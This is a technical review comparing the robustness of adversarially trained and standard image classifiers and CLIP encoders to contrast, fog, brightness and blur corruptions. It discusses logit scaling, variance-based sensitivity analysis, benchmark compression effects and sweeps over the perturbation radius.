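The probabilities and the values of y each add up to 1, so the gradient adds up to zero over the classes. For the logits 2, 1, 0 with the first class correct, the three components are −0.33, 0.24 and 0.09. The loss therefore pushes the correct logit up by as much as it pushes the others down in total, and it doesn't push the average of all the logits in either direction.

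In *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) call this an "extra degree of freedom" in the logits. They use it to train networks in which the overall level of the logits indicates how probable the picture itself is. In an ordinary classifier that level has no such purpose, so Teterwak and colleagues attribute its link with contrast and sharpness to an inductive bias, meaning a tendency of the training procedure that the loss does not require.

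The last layer suggests how such a link could arise. It usually computes each logit as a weighted sum of the previous layer's features, so the average logit is also a weighted sum of those features, with each weight averaged over all classes. Changing these average weights shifts every logit by the same amount, which does not affect the loss, so ordinary gradient descent on the loss never changes them. Only weight decay, a common penalty that shrinks all weights, does, so they remain a scaled-down copy of their random starting values.

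If sharpening strengthens the features, the average logit will move, but the model's random starting weights determine whether it moves up or down. Another robust model trained from different starting weights could have a shift curve with the opposite slope. Chance could also account for some of the difference in size between the two models' shifts. This is an inference from how such layers work, and testing it would require several networks of each kind.

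A fitted shift is also a poor measure of how predictions change, because it equals the change in the average of 1,000 logits. If a single wrong class's logit rose by 10, almost any prediction would change to that class, but the fitted shift would be only 0.01. Adding 0.3 to every logit produces a shift thirty times as large and changes no predictions.

Changing only the scale of the logits changes the loss but not the top class. The robust model's accuracy could therefore stay the same despite its large response to sharpness. The supplement doesn't report accuracy or how much of the logit change the fits leave unexplained.

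### Comparing logits on different scales

Logit changes are hard to compare between standard and adversarially trained models, because adversarial training changes the size of the logits. Seguin and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using three random starts and an L∞ radius of 8/255. In the standard CIFAR-10 networks, the largest logit was high on average, and its values were spread fairly evenly around that average. In the adversarially trained ones, it was much lower on average, with mostly small values and a long tail of large ones. The gap between the top two logits was also smaller in these networks, often close to zero and seldom above five.

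These differences depend on the stage of training and on the pictures used. Late in training, the adversarially trained networks' largest logits became high and fairly symmetrically distributed on the training pictures but stayed skewed on the test pictures. A comparison on training pictures could therefore miss most of the difference.

Robust networks tend to have small logits, but small logits alone do not make a network robust. Seguin and colleagues trained new networks to copy a teacher network's logits on unaltered pictures. Networks that copied an adversarially trained teacher classified 30.4% of attacked pictures correctly. Other networks learned from the same teacher's logit values, assigned to the classes in the order a standard teacher ranked them, and classified none correctly. A measure of sensitivity to brightness or blur should therefore not depend on the scale of the logits.

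Three hypothetical networks, A, B and C, illustrate the problem. B's logits are A's multiplied by 0.2. C responds like B, except that altering the image also adds 3 to every logit.

| Network | Logits before | Logits after | Raw change (L2) | Change after centring, divided by spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 4, 1 | 8, 5, 2 | 2.45 | 0.65 |
| B | 2, 0.8, 0.2 | 1.6, 1.0, 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| C | 2, 0.8, 0.2 | 4.6, 4.0, 3.4 | 5.22 | 0.65 |

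A, B and C all keep the same prediction, and the gap between the top two logits halves in each. Measured by raw change, however, A is five times as sensitive as B, and C is twice as sensitive as A. The last column has the same value for all three. It is calculated by subtracting the average from each set of logits, which removes any shift common to all of them, and then dividing the change by the standard deviation of the original logits.

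This would allow a fairer comparison between a robust model and a standard one, as long as the shift is reported separately. The share of the gap between the two largest logits that an alteration removes is even more relevant to accuracy, because the prediction changes once the whole gap is gone. Adversarially trained networks have many near-zero gaps, which would make an average of these shares unstable, so a median would be safer. Another option is to divide each network's logits by a temperature fitted on clean pictures, although calibration can change when pictures are corrupted.

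Averaging raw logits is also a problem because standard and adversarially trained networks are confident about different pictures. Seguin and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 test pictures within each class by confidence. Adversarially trained networks were most confident about objects with clear shapes on plain backgrounds, while standard networks were confident about a more varied set. About 11.8% of pictures had very different ranks in the two kinds of network, compared with 1.1% between two adversarially trained networks. Pictures with large logits tend to dominate an average of raw changes, and these pictures partly differ between models. Normalising picture by picture reduces this effect.

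In the ResNet-152 study, the robust and standard models' logits may differ little in scale. Teterwak and colleagues measured the L2 distance between each picture's logits and the average for its class, using ten classes. The mean was 43.78 for the robust model and 42.33 for the standard one. If those distances reflect the general size of the logits, rescaling would hardly reduce the robust model's much larger response to sharpness. Teterwak and colleagues also take the distances as support for the view that standard logits are more tightly grouped, but a 3% difference is too small to support much without a common scale for the two models.

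Sietzen, Lechner and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness*, use a measure that solves half of the problem. They built a web tool in which users alter a three-dimensional scene and immediately see how the logits of a standard and an adversarially trained classifier change. To test some of the users' observations more widely, they compared a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one. For rotated objects, they measured the change in ten logits and divided it by the standard deviation of all the logits in the reference view:

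fluctuation = Σ ‖reference logits − rotated logits‖₂ / standard deviation of the reference logits

The measure sums over the rotated views and divides by the standard deviation to make the two networks' scales comparable, but it still counts a harmless shift as movement. By this measure, the adversarially trained network fluctuated more for three of the four objects. It was also less accurate with misleading backgrounds, at 12.3% correct compared with 22.3% for the standard network and 11.1% for guessing.

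None of the ResNet-50 measurements covers brightness, contrast, sharpness or blur. The web tool has controls for darkening, contrast, and blurring textures and backgrounds, but it runs a different network, Inception-V1. The only reported expectation about image blur was one user's, that a version trained on pictures in painterly styles would be more vulnerable to it than the standard version. It was not in the scene the user tried. The study therefore didn't measure how photometric changes affect adversarially trained networks.

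### Varying several settings at once

All of these tests alter one thing at a time, whereas a real photograph may be dark, blurred and tilted together. Variance-based sensitivity analysis deals with such combinations. A researcher draws many random combinations of settings, records the network's output for each, and divides the variance of the output among the settings and their interactions. The first-order Sobol index of setting i is its share when it acts alone:

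Sᵢ = Var(average output for a given value of setting i) / Var(output)

For example, let brightness u and contrast v each be −1 or +1 with equal probability, and let a network's output be 2u + v + uv. The three terms contribute variances of 4, 1 and 1, so brightness has an index of 4/6, or 0.67, and contrast has 0.17. The remaining 0.17 comes from their interaction. A setting's total index also includes every interaction that involves it, giving 0.83 for brightness and 0.33 for contrast. Shapley values instead divide each interaction equally among the settings involved, giving 0.75 and 0.25, so they always sum to 1.

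Bahr, Poßner and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Image Classification Models Using Generalized Polynomial Chaos*, reduce the computation needed by first fitting a polynomial to the network's output. They choose its terms so that the variances of the terms add up to the variance of the polynomial. The index for brightness is the summed variance of the terms that involve only brightness, divided by the polynomial's variance.

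Researchers applied 1,000 combinations of brightness, rotation and tilt to one picture of a weld and ran the resulting images through a ResNet-18 that detects welding defects. Brightness alone accounted for 0.171 of the variance in the model's output, rotation for 0.11 and tilt for 0.37. (The paper's text gives 0.03 for brightness, but its table lists that number for the interaction of brightness and rotation.) With all its interactions included, brightness accounted for about 0.42, so testing it alone would have missed more than half of its influence. The brightness factor ranged from 0 to 2, and a narrower range would probably have given brightness a smaller share.

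In a second test, they photographed a BMW emblem under a real adjustable lamp and used a classifier from BMW's factories. Brightness alone accounted for 0.229 of the variance, and its interaction with rotation for 0.403. These shares are rougher estimates because the polynomial fitted these 100 photographs much less well than it fitted the weld results (relative error of 0.23 versus 0.057).

Bahr and colleagues avoid the main difficulties of comparing raw logits. They analyse log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a class, so adding the same constant to every logit does not affect the result. They also divide by the total variance, which removes much of the difference in scale between networks.

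Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks*, apply Sobol indices and Shapley values to units throughout three ImageNet networks: AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet-18. They divide the alterations into two sets, one that includes sharpening and Gaussian blur and another that includes brightness and contrast. They also treat the order of the alterations as a variable, since blurring a picture before erasing part of it gives a different result from blurring it afterward. Sharpening by a fixed factor of 1.5 had little influence on the convolutional layers and lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by only 0.3 points. In some deep units, sensitivity to an alteration did not fade with depth and sometimes grew.

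Kharyuk and colleagues tested only standard models. Bahr and colleagues fine-tuned their weld classifier in the ordinary way, treated BMW's classifier as a black box, and described no robust training. Running the same analysis on a robust and a standard model would show whether brightness's or blur's share of the influence differs between them. The comparison would also have to report the variances, because a network whose output barely changes can have the same indices as one whose output changes a lot.

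## Comparisons of published robust and standard models on altered images

Several groups have run other researchers' trained networks on the corruption benchmarks to find out whether they still give the right answer, which logit measurements can't show. For CIFAR-10, the two best-known comparisons use the same robust model, which Mądry and colleagues trained and released.

### One robust CIFAR-10 model and two baselines

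Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, tested a standard and an adversarially trained network on 15 corruptions. The adversarially trained network is almost certainly the released model, because its scores on every corruption are within 0.1 points of those Ford and colleagues report for that model. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the five severities, and the drop from clean accuracy in percentage points.

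| | Standard | Robust | Standard drop | Robust drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 96.3 | 87.3 | | |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 87.1 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 77.0 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 72.6 | 6.3 | 14.6 |
| Defocus blur | 84.6 | 83.6 | 11.7 | 3.7 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 82.1 | 23.5 | 5.1 |
| Motion blur | 80.8 | 80.5 | 15.5 | 6.8 |
| Zoom blur | 80.5 | 82.8 | 15.8 | 4.5 |
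| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.2 | 39.5 | 7.1 |

Brightening barely lowers either model's accuracy. The robust model's accuracy drops less, but the standard model is still almost 8 points more accurate on brightened images because it is 9 points more accurate on the unaltered ones.

The robust model does best on blur. Its accuracy falls less than the standard model's for all five kinds, and it is also more accurate on images with Gaussian, zoom or glass blur. The standard model is more accurate by 1.0 point on defocus blur and 0.3 points on motion blur. These two results are close to a tie, because sampling error alone is about 0.4 points at each severity with 10,000 test pictures.

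On fog, the robust model does worse by both measures. On contrast, it is less accurate than the standard model but loses less.

Which model does better overall depends on the metric. Averaged over the 15 corruptions, the robust model is more accurate than the standard one, at 81.0% compared with 77.3%. But its mean corruption error, which Yin and colleagues calculate relative to the standard model instead of AlexNet, is 108, worse than the standard model's 100. Dividing by the standard model's error gives great weight to corruptions on which that model makes few errors. On brightness, the robust model's error rate is 13.0% and the standard model's is 5.1%, a ratio of about 2.6. On glass blur the ratio is about 0.46. The robust model's 8-point deficit on brightness therefore counts almost three times as much as its 23-point lead on glass blur.

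Ford and colleagues compared the robust model with a different standard network. Here are their results for contrast and fog at each severity.

| Severity | Contrast, standard | Contrast, robust | Fog, standard | Fog, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.7 | 86.7 | 94.9 | 86.8 |
| 2 | 94.2 | 84.6 | 94.8 | 84.7 |
| 3 | 93.7 | 82.1 | 94.0 | 79.2 |
| 4 | 92.5 | 76.4 | 91.7 | 68.4 |
| 5 | 85.7 | 55.3 | 76.6 | 44.2 |
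| Average | 92.2 | 77.0 | 90.4 | 72.6 |

This standard network averages 92.2% on contrast, ten points more than the one in Yin and colleagues' comparison. Its clean accuracy is about 95%, so its average drop is about 3 points, compared with 10 for the robust model. Measured by accuracy drop, the robust model is less sensitive to contrast than the standard network in Yin and colleagues' comparison but more than three times as sensitive as this one, and it is less accurate than both.

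The averages also obscure how much the robust model's deficit grows with severity. On contrast, it trails the standard model by 8 points at severity 1, about the same as on clean pictures, and by 30 at severity 5. Severity 5 alone accounts for about three fifths of the average's increase over the clean deficit. On fog, the gap widens earlier, from 8 points at severity 1 to 15 at severity 3 and 32 at severity 5.

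### Why the two baselines disagree

Neither paper explains why the two standard networks differ so much on contrast. The two are within 3 points of each other on brightness, fog and every kind of blur except glass, so the second is not simply a better network.

The standard networks tested by Ford and colleagues and by Yin and colleagues probably come from different sources. Ford and colleagues write that they took both their standard and robust networks from Mądry and colleagues' release. Their results table labels the standard one as a Wide-ResNet-28-10, the architecture they used for networks they trained themselves, but its clean accuracy of 95% is closer to that of the released network (95.2%) than to that of the one Yin and colleagues tested (96.3%).

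Preprocessing most plausibly explains the difference. Per-image normalisation cancels most of a contrast change, so a network with this step should keep nearly all its accuracy until contrast is very low. As expected under this explanation, Ford and colleagues' standard network loses only 2 points between severities 1 and 4. Normalisation should help much less with fog, because fog adds a cloudy texture that keeps the image's standard deviation up. The two standard networks agree on fog.

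The networks that each group trained with random noise also fit this explanation. With noise of standard deviation up to 0.1, they average 58.9% on contrast in Ford and colleagues' results and 57.0% in Yin and colleagues', and the two sets of results disagree only for the standard networks.

If this is right, Ford and colleagues made the fairer comparison for contrast, because their two networks share a release and probably the same preprocessing. It would also count against the idea that the robust model fails at severity 5 because the remaining pattern is too faint, since preprocessing would restore the pattern's strength before it reached the network. The network would also receive an exaggerated colour cast. A colour cast varies very slowly across the picture, so this would fit Yin and colleagues' view that adversarial training makes networks more vulnerable to changes at low spatial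 frequencies.

Noise training, like adversarial training, makes networks worse at low contrast. Ford and colleagues' noise-trained network is only 19.4% accurate at severity 5, compared with 55.3% for the robust model. Different preprocessing could explain part of that gap. But Yin and colleagues probably used the same preprocessing for their standard and noise-trained networks, and noise training still lowered average accuracy on contrast from 82.3% to 57.0%.

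### Robust models on ImageNet

Ford and colleagues couldn't test adversarial training on ImageNet because they knew of no publicly released robust model in 2019. A year later, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, tested two. One was a ResNet-50 from Shafahi and colleagues, and the other was a ResNet-152 from Xie and colleagues with an added layer that removes noise from the network's internal features. Accuracy on ImageNet-C, in percent, was as follows:

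| | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, robust | ResNet-152, standard | ResNet-152, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 corruptions | 39.2 | 29.1 | 45.0 | 35.0 |
| Brightness | 68.0 | 51.1 | 71.2 | 58.8 |
| Contrast | 39.1 | 7.8 | 42.8 | 9.3 |
| Fog | 45.8 | 5.8 | 49.1 | 4.6 |
| Defocus blur | 38.7 | 21.4 | 45.1 | 22.1 |
| Motion blur | 38.7 | 30.4 | 48.4 | 30.9 |
| Zoom blur | 36.2 | 31.4 | 40.5 | 32.0 |
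| Glass blur | 26.8 | 30.8 | 32.8 | 31.7 |

Rusak and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can strongly decrease robustness to common corruptions. This is clearly true of overall accuracy on corrupted pictures, where the robust ResNet-50 scored 10.1 points below the standard one. But the robust model was already 14.7 points behind on clean pictures, at 60.5% compared with 75.2%, so its average drop in accuracy was smaller, at 31.4 points compared with 36.0.

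Lower clean accuracy cannot explain the results for contrast and fog, however. The ResNet-50 drops are:

| | Standard drop | Robust drop |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 7.2 | 9.4 |
| Contrast | 36.1 | 52.7 |
| Fog | 29.4 | 54.7 |
| Defocus blur | 36.5 | 39.1 |
| Motion blur | 36.5 | 30.1 |
| Zoom blur | 39.0 | 29.1 |
| Glass blur | 48.4 | 29.7 |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 76.1% as the standard network's clean accuracy, which would add 0.9 to each of its drops without changing which network loses more.)

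The robust model has a clean accuracy of 60.5%, and it loses almost all of this accuracy on low-contrast and foggy images. On low-contrast images it keeps about 13% of its clean accuracy, while the standard model keeps 52%. However, an attack limited to an L∞ radius of 0.001 lowers the robust model's accuracy by only 2 points, to 58.5%, and the standard model's to 18.1%.

ImageNet-C lowers contrast further than CIFAR-10-C does, but that doesn't fully explain why the robust ResNet-50 loses more accuracy than the robust CIFAR-10 model. The ResNet-50's accuracy averages 7.8% over five severities, so it is at most 39% at any one of them. At a contrast factor of 0.4, the mildest in ImageNet-C, the ResNet-50 has therefore lost at least 21 points, while the CIFAR-10 model lost only 5 at the same factor.

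The defocus blur results are also harder to explain. On CIFAR-10, the robust model's drop was much smaller than the standard model's, but on ImageNet it was slightly larger. The blur discs are similar in size relative to the pictures, with a radius between 4% and 5% of the picture's width in both benchmarks at severity 5, so a difference in blur strength isn't an obvious cause. ImageNet's 1,000 classes may require more fine detail to tell apart than CIFAR-10's ten. The networks and their training also differ, so we can't isolate the cause from these results.

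Rusak and colleagues also tested an AlexNet that Shafahi and colleagues had trained against universal perturbations, which are single patterns that cause mistakes on most pictures they are added to. This training raised average accuracy on ImageNet-C slightly, from 21.1% to 22.2%, but the gain came largely from noise. Accuracy on Gaussian noise rose from 11.4% to 20.1%, while accuracy fell from 43.5% to 36.5% on brightness, from 14.7% to 4.8% on contrast and from 18.0% to 13.1% on defocus blur. Without the noise corruptions, the average fell from 23.9% to 23.1%. The higher overall average therefore does not mean that this network handles changes in lighting and focus better.

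In contrast, Hendrycks and Dietterich had earlier reported that adversarial logit pairing, a variant of adversarial training, improved corruption robustness on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller relative of ImageNet. But Rusak and colleagues note that later work found this variant does not make networks more robust to attacks. The result is therefore weak evidence about how robustness to attacks affects performance on corrupted pictures.

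### Worst-case training without the loss on contrast

A classifier can be trained on worst cases without performing worse on low-contrast pictures. Rusak and colleagues developed a training method in which the adversary chooses a distribution of noise instead of an exact perturbation. A small generator network turns random numbers into noise, treating each pixel separately so it can't draw patterns across the picture. The noise is scaled to a fixed L2 norm of 135, about the size of Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The generator learns to make the classifier fail, while the classifier learns to resist the noise. Half of every training batch consists of clean pictures.

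The resulting ResNet-50 kept a clean accuracy of 76.0%. Its accuracy rose from 68% to 70% on brightness, from 39% to 43% on contrast and from 39% to 47% on defocus blur, but fell from 46% to 44% on fog. Its resistance to attacks improved only a little. Under the L∞ attack of radius 0.001, its accuracy was 28.6%, about half the adversarially trained network's 58.5%.

This network therefore improved on three photometric transformations with little robustness to attacks, while the adversarially trained ResNet-50 was much more robust to attacks but did worse on all three. The comparison shows that a model can gain one kind of robustness without the other. It does not show which difference between the two methods matters, because they differ in several ways, including the share of clean pictures in training.

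### JPEG compression in the released benchmark

Hendrycks and Dietterich corrupted the published ImageNet-C pictures and then saved them as JPEG files, a second alteration that discards some detail. Ford and colleagues compared these files with pictures they corrupted in memory and did not compress. On the strongest Gaussian noise, an Inception-v3 network trained with noise was 57% accurate on the uncompressed pictures and 10% accurate on the published files, although a person can hardly see the difference.

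The same problem affects low-contrast images. Ford and colleagues tested a standard Inception-v3 and one trained with noise of standard deviation up to 0.4. The table gives each model's accuracy on low-contrast images, in percent.

| Severity | Standard, uncompressed | Standard, released files | Noise-trained, uncompressed | Noise-trained, released files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.2 | 62.5 | 66.5 | 63.9 |
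| 2 | 63.4 | 55.6 | 60.6 | 57.3 |
| 3 | 53.9 | 42.0 | 47.6 | 42.4 |
| 4 | 30.7 | 16.2 | 17.3 | 13.1 |
| 5 | 9.7 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Average | 45.2 | 35.9 | 39.0 | 35.8 |

Noise training lowers accuracy on the contrast corruption by 6 points when the images are uncompressed, but on the released files the networks trained with and without noise are practically equal. The gap for fog also shrinks, from about 6 points to almost nothing. A researcher using only the released files would conclude that noise training has no effect on either corruption.

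The way JPEG works suggests why low-contrast pictures suffer. It splits a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step. Any pattern weaker than half a step disappears. Lowering the contrast weakens every pattern before the rounding, so more of them disappear. In the table, compression costs the standard network 6 points at severity 1 and 14 at severity 4. (At severity 5, the network has little accuracy left to lose.)

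Rusak and colleagues used the released files, as Hendrycks and Dietterich recommend, so that their scores would be comparable with other people's. Their figures for contrast, fog and blur therefore measure each corruption combined with compression. Yin and colleagues' test of a standard ResNet-50 on uncompressed pictures gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. Their network had nearly the same clean accuracy as Rusak and colleagues', but scored 69.8% on brightness compared with 68.0%, and 44.5% on contrast compared with 39.1%. The difference was much larger for defocus blur, at 50.2% compared with 38.7%. These are separate networks, so compression may not be responsible for all of the difference.

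Compression is unlikely to explain the robust models' steep drop in accuracy on contrast-altered images. The robust ResNet-50 is more accurate than the standard one on ImageNet-C's JPEG corruption (56.3% versus 53.4%). Compression also hurt Ford and colleagues' noise-trained network less than their standard one. If compression hurts robust models less than standard ones, the robust models' disadvantage on contrast would be even greater on uncompressed images.

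CIFAR-10-C doesn't have this problem because its creators released it as uncompressed arrays of pixel values.

### Adversarially fine-tuned CLIP encoders

Many newer systems don't train a classifier for each task and instead start from CLIP, a pair of networks trained on pictures and their captions. One network, the image encoder φ, turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. The other, the text encoder ψ, does the same for text. To classify a picture, CLIP compares its embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog". The score for class k, whose phrase is tₖ, is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings:

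fₖ(x) = cos(φ(x), ψ(tₖ))

The cosine doesn't depend on an embedding's length, so a change in contrast that only lengthened or shortened the image embedding would not change any class score. An alteration can affect the answer only if it changes the embedding's direction.

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, describe two ways to make the image encoder robust by further training on ImageNet pictures. TeCoA is ordinary adversarial training with the scores fₖ in place of logits, so it needs labels. FARE needs none. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, φ₀, and minimises:

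max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ₀(x) − φ(x + δ)‖₂²

The attacked picture's embedding should thus stay close to the original encoder's embedding of the clean picture. Croce and colleagues use a radius of 4/255 for both methods.

A FARE encoder may resemble the original CLIP more closely than a TeCoA encoder does under photometric changes. This is an inference from the two formulas, neither of which includes a term for brightness or blur. ImageNet contains dark, bright, blurry and sharp photographs. FARE trains the new encoder to reproduce the original encoder's outputs on all of them, and therefore any sensitivity to lighting. TeCoA gives a dark photograph of a dog and a bright one the same target, which encourages the encoder to ignore the difference.

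Croce and colleagues tested whether distances between embeddings match human judgements. In one of their test sets, BAPPS, people saw small patches of photographs damaged in several ways and chose which of two damaged versions looked closer to the original. Embedding distances from the CLIP encoder ViT-B/32 matched 69.1% of these choices before robust training and 74.1% after robust training with FARE. For the larger ViT-L/14, the match rose from 65.6% to 73.2% with FARE and 74.0% with TeCoA.

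A robust encoder's ranking of kinds of image damage is therefore closer to people's. This suggests that its embedding moves less for damage people consider slight than for damage they consider serious. It doesn't establish that the embedding moves less overall, or that the encoder still picks the right class.

Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, measured embedding movement more directly by adding random noise to clean pictures from 16 datasets. Adversarially fine-tuned encoders responded much less than the original CLIP. They consider this a drawback because their own defence depends on a responsive encoder. But the link between resisting attacks and resisting noise doesn't extend to brightness, so a uniform brightness change could still move a robust embedding a long way.

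Robust encoders also differ from each other on unaltered pictures. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, connected several of them to a language model that writes captions and answers questions about pictures. The average captioning score, which measures agreement with captions written by people, was 100.3 with the original CLIP encoder, 87.6 with FARE, and 85.6 with Sim-CLIP, a related method. An encoder adversarially trained from the start on a very large collection of pictures and captions scored 96.1. Its accuracy on questions about pictures was also close to the original's, at 51.9% compared with 54.6%, while FARE reached 48.5%.

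Accuracy fell most on questions that require reading text in a picture, from 42.9% with the original encoder to 31.0% with FARE and 24.9% with Sim-CLIP, but only to 39.0% with the encoder trained on the large collection. Reading small lettering depends on fine detail, which blur removes. An encoder that has stopped using fine detail would lose less accuracy under blur simply because its accuracy was already lower without blur. But FARE and Sim-CLIP were trained only on ImageNet pictures, so they may instead have lost some of their ability to recognize text.

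None of these results measures how accurately a robust CLIP encoder classifies pictures that have been brightened, blurred or reduced in contrast. Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) use a method closer to such a test in *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models*. They classify altered pictures from six fields, including driving, medicine and manufacturing, and ask a language model which alterations are realistic in each. The language model consistently selected brightness and contrast across the fields. However, the three models they compare, CLIP, SigLIP and ALIGN, are all standard.

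### Simulated changes and real cameras

The benchmark comparisons above all alter stored pictures in software, but darkening a file is different from taking a photo in a dim room. There, the camera collects less light, so random noise makes up a larger part of the picture, and it may fail to record detail in shadows. It may also compensate with a longer exposure, which blurs anything that moves. A real lighting change may therefore combine noise, on which robust models often do well, with low contrast, on which they do badly. Adding up their benchmark scores for noise and low contrast would not predict how they do on the combination.

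Bahr and colleagues took photographs under an adjustable lamp, which is closer to real conditions, but they did not compare a robust model with a standard one. To answer the question for real cameras, someone would have to photograph the same objects at several light levels and exposures, then run a matched pair of standard and robust models on the images.

### Differences besides robust training

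Comparing published models takes little work and shows how networks that people can download behave. But it is a poor way to isolate the effect of adversarial training, because the models seldom differ in that alone. The robust ResNet-152 has an extra denoising layer. The CLIP encoders in Malik and colleagues' comparison were robustly trained on very different amounts of data. Even between the two standard CIFAR-10 networks, a difference unrelated to robustness shifts accuracy on images with altered contrast by ten points.

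The comparisons also cover few models. Yin and colleagues and Ford and colleagues tested the same robust model, so their agreement on its weakness with fog is not independent confirmation. The ImageNet results add two adversarially trained networks. None of these studies trained the same robust network several times to measure how much its scores vary by chance.

Researchers usually choose the radius, the maximum size of the perturbations used in adversarial training, to make a network resist attacks of a certain size. Kireev and colleagues object that nobody had tuned the radius for corrupted images before concluding that adversarial training doesn't help with them.

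Differences in clean accuracy, at least, need not be an obstacle. Koddenbrock and colleagues use a measure called the label flip probability, which is the share of altered pictures for which the prediction differs from the one on the unaltered picture:

flip probability = share of altered pictures with f(altered x) ≠ f(x)

Measuring the share of predictions that change requires no correct labels, and it detects changes that the accuracy drop misses. Suppose that blurring 100 pictures turns 10 right answers into wrong ones and 4 wrong answers into right ones. Accuracy drops by 6 points, but at least 14 predictions have changed. This measure is not enough on its own, because a classifier that always answers "frog" would get a perfect score.

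A fairer comparison would use only the images that both networks classify correctly before any alteration, and count how many each misclassifies afterward. Both would start at 100%, so neither network's drop in accuracy would look smaller because it had already misclassified the hard images. Anyone with the two networks and the benchmark could calculate this without training anything. The published averages aren't enough, because they don't show which images each network classified correctly.

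## Experiments that vary only the training

A researcher can isolate the effect of adversarial training by training the same network several times and changing only the perturbation radius. Kireev and colleagues did this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Every copy had the same learning rates, the same random flips and crops, and 150 passes through the training images. Differences in architecture or preprocessing, which make published models hard to compare, therefore can't explain the results.

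They created each L2 perturbation with a single gradient step instead of several. One step works about as well as many at small radii, but at large radii it sometimes trains a network that resists only one-step attacks, so the results for the largest radii are a little less reliable.

### Contrast, brightness and blur at each radius

The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the five severities of CIFAR-10-C. A radius of 0 means ordinary training.

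| L2 radius | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 76.4 | 72.3 | 63.5 | 50.5 | 44.0 |
| Fog | 88.5 | 86.7 | 77.5 | 61.5 | 54.1 |
| Brightness | 93.3 | 93.2 | 92.0 | 85.4 | 79.0 |
| Defocus blur | 83.8 | 84.5 | 87.1 | 83.7 | 78.6 |
| Glass blur | 56.6 | 62.7 | 77.2 | 81.5 | 76.7 |
| All 15 corruptions | 74.6 | 78.2 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 73.7 |

Some of the decline at large radii reflects lower accuracy on all pictures, including unaltered ones. Clean accuracy was 95.1% at radius 0 and 93.6% at radius 0.1, which gives these accuracy drops in percentage points:

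| | Drop at radius 0 | Drop at radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 18.7 | 30.1 |
| Fog | 6.6 | 16.1 |
| Brightness | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Defocus blur | 11.3 | 6.5 |
| Motion blur | 16.0 | 11.3 |
| Zoom blur | 15.4 | 7.6 |
| Glass blur | 38.5 | 16.4 |

On both measures, the network now handles contrast changes worse and every kind of blur better. Its sensitivity to brightness hardly changes, because it is 1.3 points less accurate on brightened pictures and 1.5 points less accurate on clean ones.

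The drop in accuracy from contrast changes probably keeps growing beyond radius 0.1. At radii of 0.5 and 1, the networks classified 86.7% and 81.5% of JPEG-compressed pictures correctly, and their accuracy on clean pictures is probably no lower. If it is no lower, contrast changes reduce their accuracy by at least 36 and 37 points.

The drop in accuracy on contrast and fog is unlikely to be due to chance. Kireev and colleagues trained networks at nine radii, including 0, and accuracy on both corruptions fell with each increase in radius. They repeated the training from different random starts only for a related method, whose average accuracy on corrupted pictures varied by about 0.2 points.

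The result at radius 0.01 is further evidence that the weakness of the remaining pattern can't be the only cause. Accuracy on contrast had already fallen by 4 points at this radius, although even the most severe contrast setting leaves a pattern about 170 times as large as the radius.

One limit is that all the networks presumably used the same preprocessing. The standard model's low accuracy on contrast suggests that this preprocessing didn't include per-image normalisation. Adding that step could reduce the radius's effect on contrast accuracy.

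### How the average rises while contrast falls

Average accuracy on the 15 corruptions rose by 8.8 points between radius 0 and radius 0.1. The three noise corruptions account for about 5.7 of those points, with accuracy on Gaussian noise rising from 47.1% to 83.4%. Glass blur added 1.4 points, while contrast and fog together subtracted 1.6. Averaged over the 12 corruptions other than noise, accuracy rose by less than 4 points.

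The gain was also larger for heavier corruption. The adversarially trained network was more accurate than the standard one by 3.5 points at severity 1 and by 13.9 points at severity 5.

Much of the earlier disagreement about adversarial training comes from the choice of radius. With L∞ training, average accuracy was 82.7% at a radius of 1/255 but 73.8% at the usual 8/255, slightly below the standard model's 74.5%. A researcher who tried only 8/255 would conclude that adversarial training doesn't help with corruptions. Rusak and colleagues also based their negative conclusion about ImageNet on networks whose radii hadn't been tuned.

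(The radius can't be the whole story, because Ford and colleagues found an improvement on CIFAR-10-C at 8/255. Kireev and colleagues attribute the different numbers to the larger network and other training settings.)

Tuning the radius doesn't make adversarial training help with contrast, however. The best L2 radius is 0.5 for impulse noise, 0.2 for glass blur, 0.1 for defocus blur and 0.05 for frost. For contrast, fog and brightness it is 0, which means no adversarial training. The choice of 0.1 is therefore a compromise among the benchmark's corruptions, and a benchmark with more lighting changes and less noise would favour a smaller radius.

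Kireev and colleagues picked the radius using the same 15 corruptions on which they reported results, which could have inflated those results. To check, they chose it using the benchmark's four extra corruptions instead, and the best L2 radius was the same. A larger network, a Wide-ResNet-28-10, also improved, with its average rising from 75.6% to 85.5%.

### Smaller gains on larger pictures

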